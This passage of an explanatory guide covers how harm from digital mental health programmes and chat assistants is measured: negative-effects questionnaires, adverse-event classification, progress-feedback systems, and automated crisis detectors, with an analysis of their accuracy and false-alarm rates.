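Someone can finish a programme with a lower depression score even though the programme brought back memories of an assault or left them ashamed of needing help. The PHQ-9 has no question about either. Researchers have written other questionnaires with direct questions about such experiences. An answer shows only what the person reported, so a reviewer still has to judge how serious the experience was and whether the programme caused it.

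### Three instruments

Herzog, Lauff and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the unwanted*, found nine instruments for recording the negative effects of psychotherapy. They compared eight and counted 17 kinds of effect, none of which appeared in all eight. The negative effects a service can detect therefore depend partly on which instrument it uses.

**The Negative Effects Questionnaire** is a free Swedish form for patients. Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues wrote 60 candidate items and kept 32 (*Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, 2016). For each item, patients say whether it happened to them. If it did, they rate how badly it affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and say whether the treatment or other circumstances probably caused it. At the end, they can describe any negative effects the list omits.

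| Group | Items | Content | Most common report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 10 | Stress, anxiety, poor sleep, unpleasant memories, suicidal thoughts, worsening of the original problem | Unpleasant memories, 38.4% |
| Quality | 11 | Not understanding or trusting the treatment or therapist, unmet expectations, poor fit | Unmet expectations of the treatment, 33.5% |
| Hopelessness | 4 | Losing the belief that things can improve or that help is possible | Thinking the problem could not get better, 25.3% |
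| Failure | 3 | Lower self-esteem, loss of faith in oneself, feeling less competent | Lower self-esteem, 18.4% |
| Stigma | 2 | Fear or shame about other people knowing | Fear of others finding out, 13.5% |
| Dependency | 2 | Reliance on the treatment or the therapist | Dependency on the treatment, 11.3% |

These percentages are not estimates of how common the effects are in ordinary treatment. Of the 653 people who answered, 464 had responded to a newspaper article and a radio programme about the negative effects of therapy, and the other 189 had used a self-help app for social anxiety.

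The researchers validated the form using factor analysis, which groups items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They dropped items about internet treatment, such as dissatisfaction with the interface, because these correlated weakly with the rest. Weak correlation is a good reason to drop a question from a depression scale, where every item should measure the same thing, but not from a list of unwanted events, because someone whose private data leaked may have no other complaint. Herzog and colleagues argue that coverage matters most in a tool for recording events.

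In *The Negative Effects Questionnaire* (2019), Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues tested the form on 564 people in five trials and shortened it to 20 items, again by removing questions that did not fit a single scale. About half of participants reported at least one negative effect of treatment. (The paper gives 50.9 per cent, but its count of 281 people is 49.8 per cent.) The total score could not reliably separate people with many negative effects from people with few, so a provider should read the individual answers rather than set an alarm on the total. For monitoring a digital service, the 32-item version with added questions about the product seems the better choice, unless its length puts people off.

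**The Inventory for the Assessment of Negative Effects of Psychotherapy (INEP)** is a German questionnaire with 21 items covering changes in the person, relationships, stigma, money worries, dependence on the therapist and malpractice. *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program* gives the example "I feel addicted to my therapist". In the version described in *Few negative effects of psychotherapy in a psychiatric day hospital*, the first six items run from −3 to +3, so people can report changes for better or worse, and the rest run from 0 to 3. People can attribute a change to the treatment, to other circumstances or to both. "Both" is often the most honest answer, but the Swedish form does not offer it.

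*Frequencies and Predictors of Negative Effects in Routine Inpatient and Outpatient Psychotherapy* scores side effects by counting how many of the first 15 items a person attributes to therapy. The last six items concern malpractice and include feeling hurt by the therapist's statements. Anyone who agrees with even one of these six gets no side-effect score, on the grounds that side effects can occur only in correctly performed treatment. If a deployer applied the same rule to a chat assistant, the side-effect count would leave out users who were hurt by a reply.

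Of the instruments Herzog and colleagues reviewed, the INEP was the only one whose developers had checked its scores against an outside measure, patients' satisfaction with therapy. But researchers who study digital programmes keep rewriting it, and that check doesn't automatically apply to the new versions. The trial protocol *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters* uses an 18-item version that omits the questions about a therapist. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of guided Internet- and mobile-based CBT for adolescents* uses a 23-item version for online programmes. On the bipolar items, −3 means "worse" in the chatbot version and "better" in the other, so anyone comparing results should check the direction first. The adolescent trial also gives the form only to people who receive the programme, so their answers can't be compared with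 the control group's.

**Linden's checklist** is for clinicians. Michael Linden, a German psychiatrist, listed 16 kinds of unwanted event, including new symptoms, strain in the family, sick leave and stigma. He also included a very good relationship with the therapist, presumably because it can turn into dependence. According to *Evaluating the UE‐ATR Checklist*, the clinician chooses one of eight contexts in which each event developed, such as a treatment procedure or the relationship with the therapist, and then rates the event's severity and its relation to treatment on five-point scales.

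Linden meant the checklist as an aid to attention, so it has not been validated in the usual way. It also depends on a clinician noticing problems. *The preliminary development and psychometric properties of the Psychotherapy Side Effects Scale* cites research in which only 10 to 28 per cent of therapists were aware of side effects in psychotherapy, and therapists missed nearly 80 per cent of negative outcomes. An unguided programme has no clinician, but a safety reviewer can apply Linden's two rating scales to a user's report.

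### How many events each method finds

Reported rates of negative effects vary widely between studies. Rozental and colleagues (2019) cite a national survey in which 5.2 per cent of people reported "lasting bad effects" from treatment, compared with 58.7 per cent of psychiatric patients who completed the INEP and 92.9 per cent of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who completed a third questionnaire. Because both the patients and the questions differed, these figures don't show how much of the variation is due to wording. Still, a question about lasting effects will miss most temporary ones.

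*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a 2023 systematic review by Taher's group, includes a pilot in which 81 people used a positive-psychology programme for depression and answered different questions about harm. At follow-up, 14.8 per cent had worse depression, but only 4.8 per cent felt that the programme had made them worse. At the end of treatment, 22.6 per cent felt that they or their problems were not taken seriously in the programme, which no depression scale measures.

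The review covers 23 studies. In 13 of them, researchers actively asked participants about adverse events. (The text says 10, but the studies it lists and the percentage it gives both come to 13.) Two relied on spontaneous reports, and eight collected no safety data. Five of the trials show how much the yield varies:

| Trial | How researchers learned of events | People | Events | Events per 100 people |
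|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online treatment soon after trauma | Weekly questions | 102 | 98 | 96 |
| EMPOWER, a relapse-prevention app for psychosis | Regular contact with participants | 74 | 54 | 73 |
| SlowMo, a digitally supported therapy for paranoia | Active collection over 24 weeks | 362 | 54 | 15 |
| gameChange, a virtual-reality therapy for psychosis | Spontaneous reports | 346 | 54 | 16 |
| Sleepio, a sleep programme, tested on students | Spontaneous reports | 3,755 | 0 | 0 |

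Zero is not a believable count of unwanted health events among the 3,755 people in the Sleepio trial over several weeks. According to the review, the same trial found a sustained increase in mania with treatment. The gameChange trial did not ask participants about unwanted events, yet it recorded about as many per person as SlowMo. But its participants had psychosis, and 20 of its 54 events were serious. Staff probably hear about a patient's hospital admission whether or not they ask. A company whose users download an app at home would not hear about admissions this way.

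Spontaneous reporting also requires people to know where to report. In Britain, anyone can report a suspected side effect of a digital therapy through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card Scheme if the therapy counts as a medical device. Of the digital mental health specialists Taher and colleagues polled for their 2024 study, 83 per cent said they had not known this.

Conversation can reveal problems that no standard list contains. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) describes how a peer support worker telephoned participants in the EMPOWER trial every two weeks. The trial recorded 13 app-related events in 11 people, about a quarter of the 42 who had the app. Some said the app's questions forced them to think about being unwell. One personalised question brought back traumatic memories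 of psychosis, and one person worried after losing the phone the trial had provided.

None of these trials randomly assigned people to a prompted list, an open question or spontaneous reporting, so the size of the difference is unknown. A list probably yields the most events, because it reminds people of things they had forgotten. It may also lead them to report things they wouldn't otherwise have attributed to treatment. An open question avoids that, but it favours people who write easily and remember well. A service can ask the open question first and then give the list, so that the list doesn't influence the open answer. *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of guided internet-based interventions in the indicated prevention* combines a 22-item INEP with an open question that also covers when each problem began.

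Some researchers worry that asking about harm could create it, since people who expect a side effect are more likely to notice one. Herzog and colleagues call this a hypothesis that still needs testing in psychological treatment. However, *Reflection on the RANZCP position on the adverse effects of psychotherapy* reports that patients tend to react well when therapists suggest that they rate unwanted events together. The worry is a reason to word the questions neutrally and to ask about benefits too, but not a reason to stop asking about harm.

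### Classifying one event

Jonas, an invented user, starts an unguided programme for panic disorder. He has been having about one panic attack a week. The lesson in week two includes breathing fast for a minute to bring on the sensations he fears, a common CBT exercise. He has four attacks that week and also starts a new job. He answers yes to the programme's weekly question about whether anything has got worse. A reviewer would then work through five steps.

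1. *What happened.* The reviewer writes down the facts before forming an opinion. Jonas had four attacks. The first began during the exercise, two woke him at night, and he missed a day of work. The service also needs a counting rule, because this could be four events or a single event, "increase in panic attacks".
2. *Severity.* This is how bad the event was for the person. Linden's scale runs from 1 (mild, without consequences) to 5 (extremely severe, requiring hospitalisation or life-threatening). A missed day of work fits 3, "noticeable, minor consequences".
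3. *Seriousness.* This is a formal test of the outcome. Jonas did not die, come close to death, enter hospital or suffer lasting disability, so the event is not serious. If he had mistaken the first attack for a heart attack and a hospital had kept him overnight, it would have been serious, even if the attack itself was no worse.
4. *Expectedness.* The reviewer compares the event with a list of likely reactions that the provider drew up in advance. If the list includes brief anxiety during the exercise, the first attack is arguably expected. The attacks at night are not. An expected event can still be unacceptable, but an unexpected one may be the first sign of a problem that nobody foresaw.
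5. *Relatedness.* Gómez Bergin and colleagues recommend looking at the timing, checking whether the symptom had occurred before and asking for the person's own opinion. The timing points to the exercise. The earlier attacks and the new job point elsewhere. On Linden's scale, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (related), a fair rating is 3, "possibly related". If Jonas stops the exercise and has only one attack the next week, the reviewer could raise it to 4, "probably related". Panic attacks fluctuate, though, and a very bad week is often followed by a better one, so a 5 would be hard to defend.

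In some trials, staff judge whether an event is related to the intervention before they report it. Under the protocol *Walk-and-talk versus conventional psychotherapy for men with depressive symptoms*, psychologists report only the events they consider related or probably related, so no other reviewer sees the ones they wrongly dismiss. The rules in *Efficacy, moderators and mediators of cognitive behavioural analysis system of psychotherapy (CBASP)* are better because therapists record every adverse event, whatever its cause, and a safety board oversees their judgements about causation.

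Gómez Bergin and colleagues also suggest a way for reviewers to rely less on timing when judging cause. Before a trial starts, the developers can write down how each part of the programme should work and then how it could do harm, an approach known as "dark logic". For Jonas's exercise, they might write that it should teach users that a racing heart is harmless, but that someone who stops halfway could become more afraid of it. If Jonas's account matches this predicted harm, the case for a link is stronger.

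As in the suicide prevention trial, reviewing events one by one cannot give a rate of harm. In the trial of online treatment after trauma, 51 treated people reported 63 events, including panic attacks, sleep problems and intrusive memories, while the 51 people on the waiting list reported 35. Taken at face value, the difference attributes only 28 of the 63 events to treatment, but a reviewer reading them one at a time could reasonably call nearly all of them possibly related to it. The difference could also be due to chance, since the odds ratio for reporting any event was 1.66, with an interval from 0.68 to 4.05. People's own judgements about cause have the same weakness, including those behind most of the 784 negative effects in the Swedish trial of emotional awareness therapy. Rating whether each event was related to treatment is more useful for finding lessons that need rewriting.

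### What trials report

Few trials take anything like these five steps. Gómez Bergin and colleagues searched 2,546 entries in a trial registry and found 23 completed trials of digital interventions with a published protocol and published main results. Sixteen mentioned adverse events somewhere, but only six reported any in their main paper. Seven stated that there were none, and two said that adverse events were "not applicable". Six trials referred to how serious events were, and two to whether they were expected. The number that referred to whether events were related to the intervention is given as four in the review's abstract and five in its text.

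Researchers in several trials listed participants' reasons for dropping out that met the definition of an adverse event, in some cases a serious one, but did not count them as adverse events. Researchers were more likely to mention adverse events in trials that offered support in person than in trials with only remote support, but they did not report more of them.

In the review by Taher's group, eight of 23 studies collected no safety data. The proportion across the field is probably higher, because the review's search favoured papers that discussed safety. Seven papers reported that no adverse events had occurred, but three of those came from studies that had collected no safety data, and a fourth, on the Sleepio trial, relied on spontaneous reports. So "no adverse events" may mean only that nobody asked. Trials of mental health apps leave out adverse events even more often, with only 55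 of 171 reporting on them at all.

### Distress that may be part of treatment

Taher's group could calculate odds ratios for only six trials, and one showed a clear difference. In that trial, 15 of 47 people in a therapist-guided online programme for body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance) reported mild adverse events, compared with 6 of 47 who received supportive therapy (odds ratio 3.2, interval 1.12 to 9.19). Most of the events were increased anxiety or low well-being early on, and they had passed by three months for everyone except four people in the programme group. Two of the four were sleeping badly because of anxiety, which they attributed to exposure exercises, in which people deliberately face what they fear.

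The trial's researchers concluded that the programme was safe, while the review criticised them for overlooking the difference between the groups. Both positions are reasonable, because the programme probably caused distress but most of it was brief. The dispute is over whether such distress should count as a safety problem.

Taher and colleagues put that question to their 2024 panel in a Delphi study, in which experts vote anonymously, see how the group voted and then vote again. Twenty experts took part, 18 completed the final round, and consensus required 80 per cent agreement. Eighty-nine per cent agreed that short-term distress from facing painful experiences or frightening situations is part of therapy and "should not be considered an adverse event or safety concern". Eighty-three per cent agreed that short-term deterioration must still be monitored in case it leads to harm. At least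 13 of the 18 must have agreed with both statements.

Following both is hard in practice. If staff do not record distress as an adverse event, they have little to monitor. They can solve this by recording it as expected and not serious, which does not imply that anything has gone wrong. The panel was also less relaxed about deterioration than the 89 per cent suggests. Only 22 per cent agreed that deterioration is normal and integral to psychological treatment, and 78 per cent would call even a temporary deterioration a side effect if it was clearly linked to the intervention.

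There is little evidence that such distress helps people. In a trial of online self-help for suicidal thoughts, half of the 28 people who reported negative effects made clinically significant improvements, but Taher's group points out that this means little without the same figure for people who reported none. Some researchers argue that people with more adverse events tend to have worse outcomes. Anyone whose distress makes them leave a programme has also suffered without getting the benefit of the treatment.

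The panel wanted programmes to warn users about temporary distress, explain the reason for each exercise and set a level of deterioration at which users get more support, such as a face-to-face appointment. In an unguided programme, a warning such as "You may feel worse before you feel better" will help some people persist, but it may also persuade someone like Jonas to carry on with an exercise that is harming him. A safer message would include a limit, such as advice to stop and seek help if the extra attacks continue for another week.

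This defence is much weaker for general-purpose chat assistants. The experts were voting on distress within a therapy, where an exercise has a purpose and somebody has planned what follows it. A conversation that leads a user deeper into painful memories usually has no such purpose or plan, so a deployer should not dismiss the resulting distress as part of a therapeutic process.

### A wider definition of serious

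The standard definition of a serious adverse event comes from drug trials, and 94 per cent of the panel thought it unfit for mental health interventions. It includes birth defects, which 83 per cent considered an implausible result of a digital programme, but it can leave out a suicide attempt that did not lead to hospital. The panel agreed that the following should count as serious, with or without a hospital admission:

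- a suicide attempt (94 per cent)
- an increase in intentional self-harm (100 per cent)
- an increase in harm towards others (100 per cent)
- a seizure caused by flashes on the screen (100 per cent)
- any harm that lasts longer than six months (89 per cent)

Death, hospital admission and disability would still count as serious events. Half of the panel disagreed that triggering a panic attack is a serious event, and 61 per cent disagreed that trauma-related flashbacks are. Deterioration that forces someone to seek help elsewhere fell just short of consensus, at 78 per cent.

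The six-month rule would capture damage that the old definition excludes, such as months of insomnia that never lead to a hospital admission. But a provider that stops contacting users after ten weeks will never observe such an event, and one that keeps in touch will learn that it was serious only six months after it began. The rule also applies to "harm", which suggests that a reviewer must decide what caused the event before deciding whether it is serious. A provider could avoid this by applying the rule to any new or worsened problem that lasts six months, whatever its cause, and then judging relatedness as usual.

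No patients or carers sat on the panel, and 65 per cent of its members worked in higher education. Newer British guidance partly corrects this. For *Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health*, Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2026) first held a workshop of eight academics and five people with lived experience of mental health problems. They then consulted 12 people from research, regulation and lived-experience backgrounds, again requiring 80 per cent agreement.

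The guidance covers trial oversight, definitions of adverse events, monitoring, transparent procedures, new or unexpected events, and the quality of reporting. It is meant as a minimum standard for UK researchers and developers, to use alongside existing guidelines. It is designed for trials, which have enrolled participants, a fixed end date and usually a committee to review events. A company with a public chat assistant would have to decide who reviews events and how long to follow up a user who reports a problem.

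## Noticing worsening while the person is still using the service

Services usually receive reports of harm after it has happened, and Marta's service learned that she had got worse only when she finished the course. To act sooner, a service needs to look for signs of worsening while people are still using it. It can give people the same questionnaire every week and compare their scores with those of earlier users, or it can use software to analyse what they write. Researchers have studied the first method since 2001, mostly in therapy with a human therapist, and it has not clearly reduced deterioration. The second method is much newer. It can find most mentions of suicide or self-harm, but it doesn't measure whether anyone is getting worse.

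### Scores against an expected course

In the best-known system, from the American psychologist Michael Lambert, patients regularly fill in his 45-question Outcome Questionnaire, and software compares each total with the course that earlier patients followed. *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health* explains how researchers estimate such a course. They pool many people's records, calculate the average starting score and the average rate of change, and set a warning line that only the worst-scoring few per cent cross. A patient who crosses it is "not on track", and the therapist gets an alert. Some systems also give the therapist clinical support tools, which are extra questionnaires and instructions for finding out what is going wrong.

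Suppose people who started Marta's programme with a PHQ-9 score of 11 averaged 9 by week four, and nine in ten scored 13 or lower. If Marta scores 14 that week, the service gets an alert six weeks before she finishes, even though her score has risen only three points, half of what the reliable change rule requires. The method also works for Ines, who started at 22 and so cannot rise by six points. If people with her starting score have usually fallen to 17 by week four, a score of 23 is unusually high.

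However, a threshold set at the worst tenth will flag about a tenth of ordinary users at every check, many of whom would have finished no worse than they started. An alert means that someone is doing worse than expected, which does not necessarily mean they have deteriorated.

Therapists need help identifying patients who will get worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians predicted which of their patients would deteriorate. They named 3 out of 550, but 40 deteriorated.

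### Whether feedback prevents deterioration

Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart (2010), in *Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure*, concluded that two of the three kinds of feedback they examined prevented treatment failure. Lambert, Whipple and Kleinstäuber (2018), in *Collecting and Delivering Progress Feedback*, reported less deterioration among clients the system had predicted would do badly. In their 2018 commentary, Rozental and colleagues named fewer deteriorations and fewer non-responses as the main advantages of monitoring.

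The largest meta-analysis is less favourable. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 of a standard deviation, a small effect, and cut dropout from 24.5 to 20.9 per cent. In the 26 studies with figures on deterioration, 5.4 per cent of patients got worse without feedback and 4.6 per cent with it. The odds ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.01. (The paper prints it the other way up, as 1.16.)

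The data are therefore compatible with a reduction of about a quarter in the odds of deterioration, or with none. If the true rates were 5.4 and 4.6 per cent, a single trial would need more people than all 58 studies enrolled, about 11,600 per group, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

The way a service gives feedback may matter more than whether it gives any. The odds ratio for deterioration was 0.78 where therapists had training in the system and 1.23 where they had none. It was 0.74 for systems that used an expected course and 1.23 for those that only showed therapists the raw scores. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the researchers tested more than a dozen characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. For patients who were not on track, the average benefit was 0.36 of a standard deviation with support tools, 0.12 with an expected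 course alone and 0.04 with raw scores.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment*, Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues (2022) included only randomised trials. They found almost the same overall effect (0.14) and a larger one for patients not on track (0.29). But they rated many of the trials as low in quality and noted that many used the same questionnaire to give feedback and to measure the outcome. A patient who discusses the same questions with a therapist every week may learn to answer them differently. In the 2021 meta-analysis, the benefit was 0.19 when researchers used the same questionnaire for both purposes and 0.08 when they measured the outcome with a separate one.

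Many therapists also ignore the feedback. According to the 2024 review by de Jong and colleagues, up to half of clinicians in some trials did not use it in their decisions, and in one trial a third never opened a report. The trials may therefore underestimate how much feedback could help if therapists used it well. The review also cites studies in which alerts brought no benefit and may have demoralised people, because they came without instructions on what to do next.

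Internet programmes can respond to an alert by changing the treatment. In *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures* (2019), an algorithm assessed 251 people early in a guided programme for insomnia. Those at risk of treatment failure were randomly assigned either to continue as before or to have therapists adapt their treatment, and the adapted treatment worked better.

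### When no clinician receives the alert

Unguided programmes often send the alert to the user. *Internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) for perinatal anxiety and depression*, a trial protocol, gives unusually explicit rules for this. A user gets an automatic email if their PHQ-9 score rises by one standard deviation or reaches 23, or if they score above 1 on a question about suicidal thoughts. The email reports the increase and lists places to get help. A clinician monitors these emails and telephones the user if necessary.

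Other programmes work without a clinician. In *Use of a Fully Automated Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy Intervention*, the program told anyone with a PHQ-9 score of 20 or more to see a doctor, and by the third assessment it gave the same advice to anyone scoring 10 or more. The second rule would include someone who had simply failed to improve. *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research* describes an Australian programme for people with suicidal thoughts that had a better fallback. It told high-scoring users to ring a call-back service. If they had not done so within two days, it sent them a reminder and asked the service to ring them.

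All these rules depend on people answering the questionnaire, and users in difficulty may stop answering. The guided service in *Effects of Baseline Problematic Alcohol and Drug Use* therefore also alerts the therapist when a patient has been silent for seven days. In an unguided programme, most people eventually go silent, so the same rule would produce far more alerts than anyone could follow up.

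None of these programmes tested its messages separately from the rest of the treatment. The closest evidence comes from DISCOVER, a German trial of automated feedback after online depression screening. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 948 people who had scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 but had no recent diagnosis or treatment. One group received a standard message saying that they had significant symptoms and should seek a professional diagnosis. The second received a version tailored to their answers, and the third received no result.

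Deterioration in depression did not clearly differ between the groups. But after one month, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent in 12.3 per cent of people who received the standard message, compared with 8.1 per cent with the tailored message and 6.4 per cent with none. The difference between the standard message and no message was statistically significant (p = .01). By six months there was no clear difference.

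This may well be a chance finding. The researchers made 16 such comparisons, and if feedback had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of at least one p value that low. They also excluded people who never opened their feedback, but could not make the same exclusion in the group that received none. The trial tested a single message about a high score, and a warning that someone's score has risen could have a different effect. Still, a provider cannot assume that an automatic message is harmless or helpful. According to *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?*, the main result of DISCOVER was that the feedback neither reduced depression nor led people to sufficient care.

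### Software that reads conversations

Most people who use a chat assistant never fill in a questionnaire, but they leave a transcript. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested ASTRA, a system that reads whole conversations. ASTRA uses a language model, GPT-5-Chat, with instructions written by clinicians. The model answers eight yes-or-no questions about each conversation, four about the user and four about the assistant.

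Three clinicians wrote 100 artificial therapy conversations, each roughly 15 to 60 turns long. They made about half of the risks obvious, such as a plan for suicide, and half subtle, such as a remark that life is pointless. Two people rated every conversation using ASTRA's instructions, and a third settled disagreements. In the results, sensitivity is the share of conversations with a problem that ASTRA flagged, and specificity is the share of conversations without the problem that it did not flag.

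| What ASTRA looked for | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| User: thoughts of self-harm | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.00) | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.00) |
| User: thoughts of harming others | 0.94 (0.71 to 1.00) | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.00) |
| User: flirting | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.00) | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.00) |
| User: using the tool for something else | 0.85 (0.55 to 0.98) | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.00) |
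| Assistant: poor reply to self-harm | 0.74 (0.54 to 0.90) | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.00) |
| Assistant: poor reply to harming others | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.00) | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.00) |
| Assistant: flirting | 0.94 (0.71 to 1.00) | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.00) |
| Assistant: rude, repetitive or inappropriate | 0.68 (0.46 to 0.85) | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.00) |

ASTRA found every conversation in which the user hinted at self-harm, but it missed about a quarter of those in which the assistant responded badly. Bad replies matter at least as much to someone monitoring a product, because the deployer can fix them, while a user's despair may have nothing to do with the assistant. They are probably harder to detect because the fault is often an omission, such as failing to ask a follow-up question, and the model has to compare the reply with what a good one would have included.

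The intervals are wide because there were few cases. The sensitivity of 1.00 comes from 21 conversations, and the 0.74 from 17 out of 23. The raters used the same instructions as the software, so the test measured whether ASTRA applied the definitions as people do, not whether the definitions were right. After the first 50 conversations, the researchers expanded the instructions to cover harm to children, and sensitivity for rude remarks fell from 0.79 to 0.55. The drop could be chance, since the model can give different answers to the same transcript. Szoke and colleagues state that ASTRA is not ready for real use.

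*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot that used a similar detector with real users. The American company Spring Health paid 125 adults to use its prototype for about an hour a week over two weeks. Software checked for signs of harm to the user, by the user or from somebody else, and the company had deliberately made it oversensitive. Ten people (8 per cent) triggered an alert. A clinician read each flagged transcript within two hours and decided that none of the users needed a phone call. Some had mentioned death in connection with a panic attack or a loved one, and others had described ordinary conflicts.

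In the pilot, the company reviewed all ten alerts quickly. At the same alert rate, a service with a million users would have 80,000 transcripts to review every two weeks, which would occupy about 170 full-time clinicians if each transcript took ten minutes. The pilot also provides little evidence about accuracy. The company had excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, so there were few real cases to find, and the paper describes no check of the unflagged conversations.

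### A test on real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far, which covers 20,000 sessions with Ash, a chatbot made for mental health. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can respond to a risk by giving the number of a crisis line. Separately, a classifier scans the user's messages for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, first with a fast model that catches as much as possible and then with a slower one that removes false alarms. If both detect a risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources.

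The researchers ran another language model over every session four times to find what the classifier had missed. It flagged 800 sessions, of which the classifier had already caught 456. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those. The remaining three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one of them, the user had agreed to contact somebody, but the chatbot gave no number.

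On these figures, the classifier caught at most 85 per cent of real cases (456 out of 536). The true figure is probably lower, because nobody confirmed the 456 and nobody read the sessions that the second model did not flag. The paper's failure rate of 0.38 per cent is the three failed sessions as a share of all 800 flagged ones, including 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. As a share of the 536 real cases, the rate is 0.56 per cent, which is still low. But a session counted as a success if the crisis number appeared, whatever the person did next.

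Artificial conversations tend to leave out details such as private codes. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to it. When they later used only the code, the classifier did not flag it, but the chatbot recognised the symbols from earlier and offered crisis resources.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose a million people use an assistant and 1,500 of them are at risk, the same 0.15 per cent as in OpenAI's estimate of severe distress. A detector with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. With 99 per cent specificity, it also flags 1 per cent of the other 998,500 people, which is 9,985. About 12 per cent of its alerts are therefore correct, and at 95 per cent specificity the share falls to about 3 per cent.

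| | 99% specificity | 95% specificity | 99% specificity, then a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,215 |
| False alerts | 9,985 | 49,925 | 499 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 12% | 3% | 71% |
| People at risk who are missed | 150 | 150 | 285 |

The last column adds a second detector, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, that checks only the people flagged by the first. Ash's two-stage classifier is based on the same reasoning. The second step removes most of the false alerts, but nearly twice as many people at risk are missed. The calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but two language models may well misread the same joke or song lyric.

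The first detector's specificity would have to be about 99.86 per cent for half of its alerts to be right. ASTRA's perfect score for users' self-harm is far too imprecise to establish that, because its interval starts at 0.95. The result is therefore compatible with a detector whose alerts would be wrong 97 per cent of the time in this population. Repeated use also makes a false alert more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent, someone who has 20 harmless conversations in a month has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alert.

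A much larger share of the same detector's alerts is correct where risk is common. In the Ash audit, up to 2.7 per cent of sessions involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At that rate, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, about 71 per cent of alerts would be correct. A deployer of a general-purpose assistant therefore cannot rely on a mental health app's published share of correct alerts.

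Szoke and colleagues compare safety monitors to smoke detectors, which manufacturers may set to go off too easily because a missed fire is worse than a false alarm. The argument is sound if a false alarm does little harm. A banner with a helpline number may annoy a user who was only quoting a poem, but sending emergency services to that person's home is a serious intrusion, so a service should have a clinician read the conversation first.

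### A crisis is not a deterioration

A crisis detector flags what someone writes but doesn't measure how much that person has changed. Marta could have got worse through poor sleep, low energy and loss of interest without ever writing about suicide, and a detector like Ash's would have had nothing to flag. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years and mentions them weekly, on the other hand, will trigger an alert each time, even while slowly getting better.

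Alert counts cannot replace a deterioration rate, because they rise when a deployer makes the detector more sensitive and fall when unhappy users leave. They also cover only the problems the detector is designed to find. Stamatis and colleagues looked only for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and they warn that other problems, such as mania or an assistant that reinforces delusions, may show different patterns.

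Software could in principle look for a trend in someone's messages over several weeks. Before trusting it, a deployer would have to compare its output with repeated questionnaire scores from the same people. None of the detectors described here has been tested this way.

### After the alert

*Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026) describes what clinicians did after questionnaire alerts in two American trials. One trial tested computerised CBT with 69 veterans who had depression or suicidal thoughts, and the other tested an app for sailors.

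| | Veterans | Sailors |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 69 | 279 |
| Alerts | 200 | 55 |
| Attempts to contact the person | 125 | 55 |
| Person reached | 89 | 38 |
| Raised risk, among those reached | 6 (7%) | 18 (47%) |

In the veterans' trial, the clinicians did not follow up 75 of the alerts, mostly because the person's answers were consistent with their earlier ones. In the 89 contacts they made, they judged the risk to be low in 83, intermediate in five and high in one. The sailors triggered far fewer alerts per person, but almost half of those reached had a raised risk. The two trials used slightly different questions and risk categories, so these proportions are not strictly comparable. Even so, a deployer should expect how often an alert indicates raised risk to depend on who is using the product.

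An alert can be correct even when a clinician rates the risk as low over the telephone. Many of the veterans did have suicidal thoughts, but the clinician judged that they were in no immediate danger. That judgement required a trained person, the veterans' earlier answers and sometimes their medical records.

About three in ten attempts failed to reach the person, although both teams had collected telephone numbers and locations in advance. A company whose users sign up with only an email address would reach far fewer people. The clinicians checked for alerts only on working days, so someone who answered on a Friday night could wait until Monday.

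For most chat assistants, the first response therefore has to happen inside the conversation. When Ash's classifier confirms a risk, the app shows its banner and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. This is quick and needs no contact details, but the audit did not track whether users rang the number. That is worth checking because self-harm increased in the suicide prevention trial.

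## What is known about harm from chat assistants

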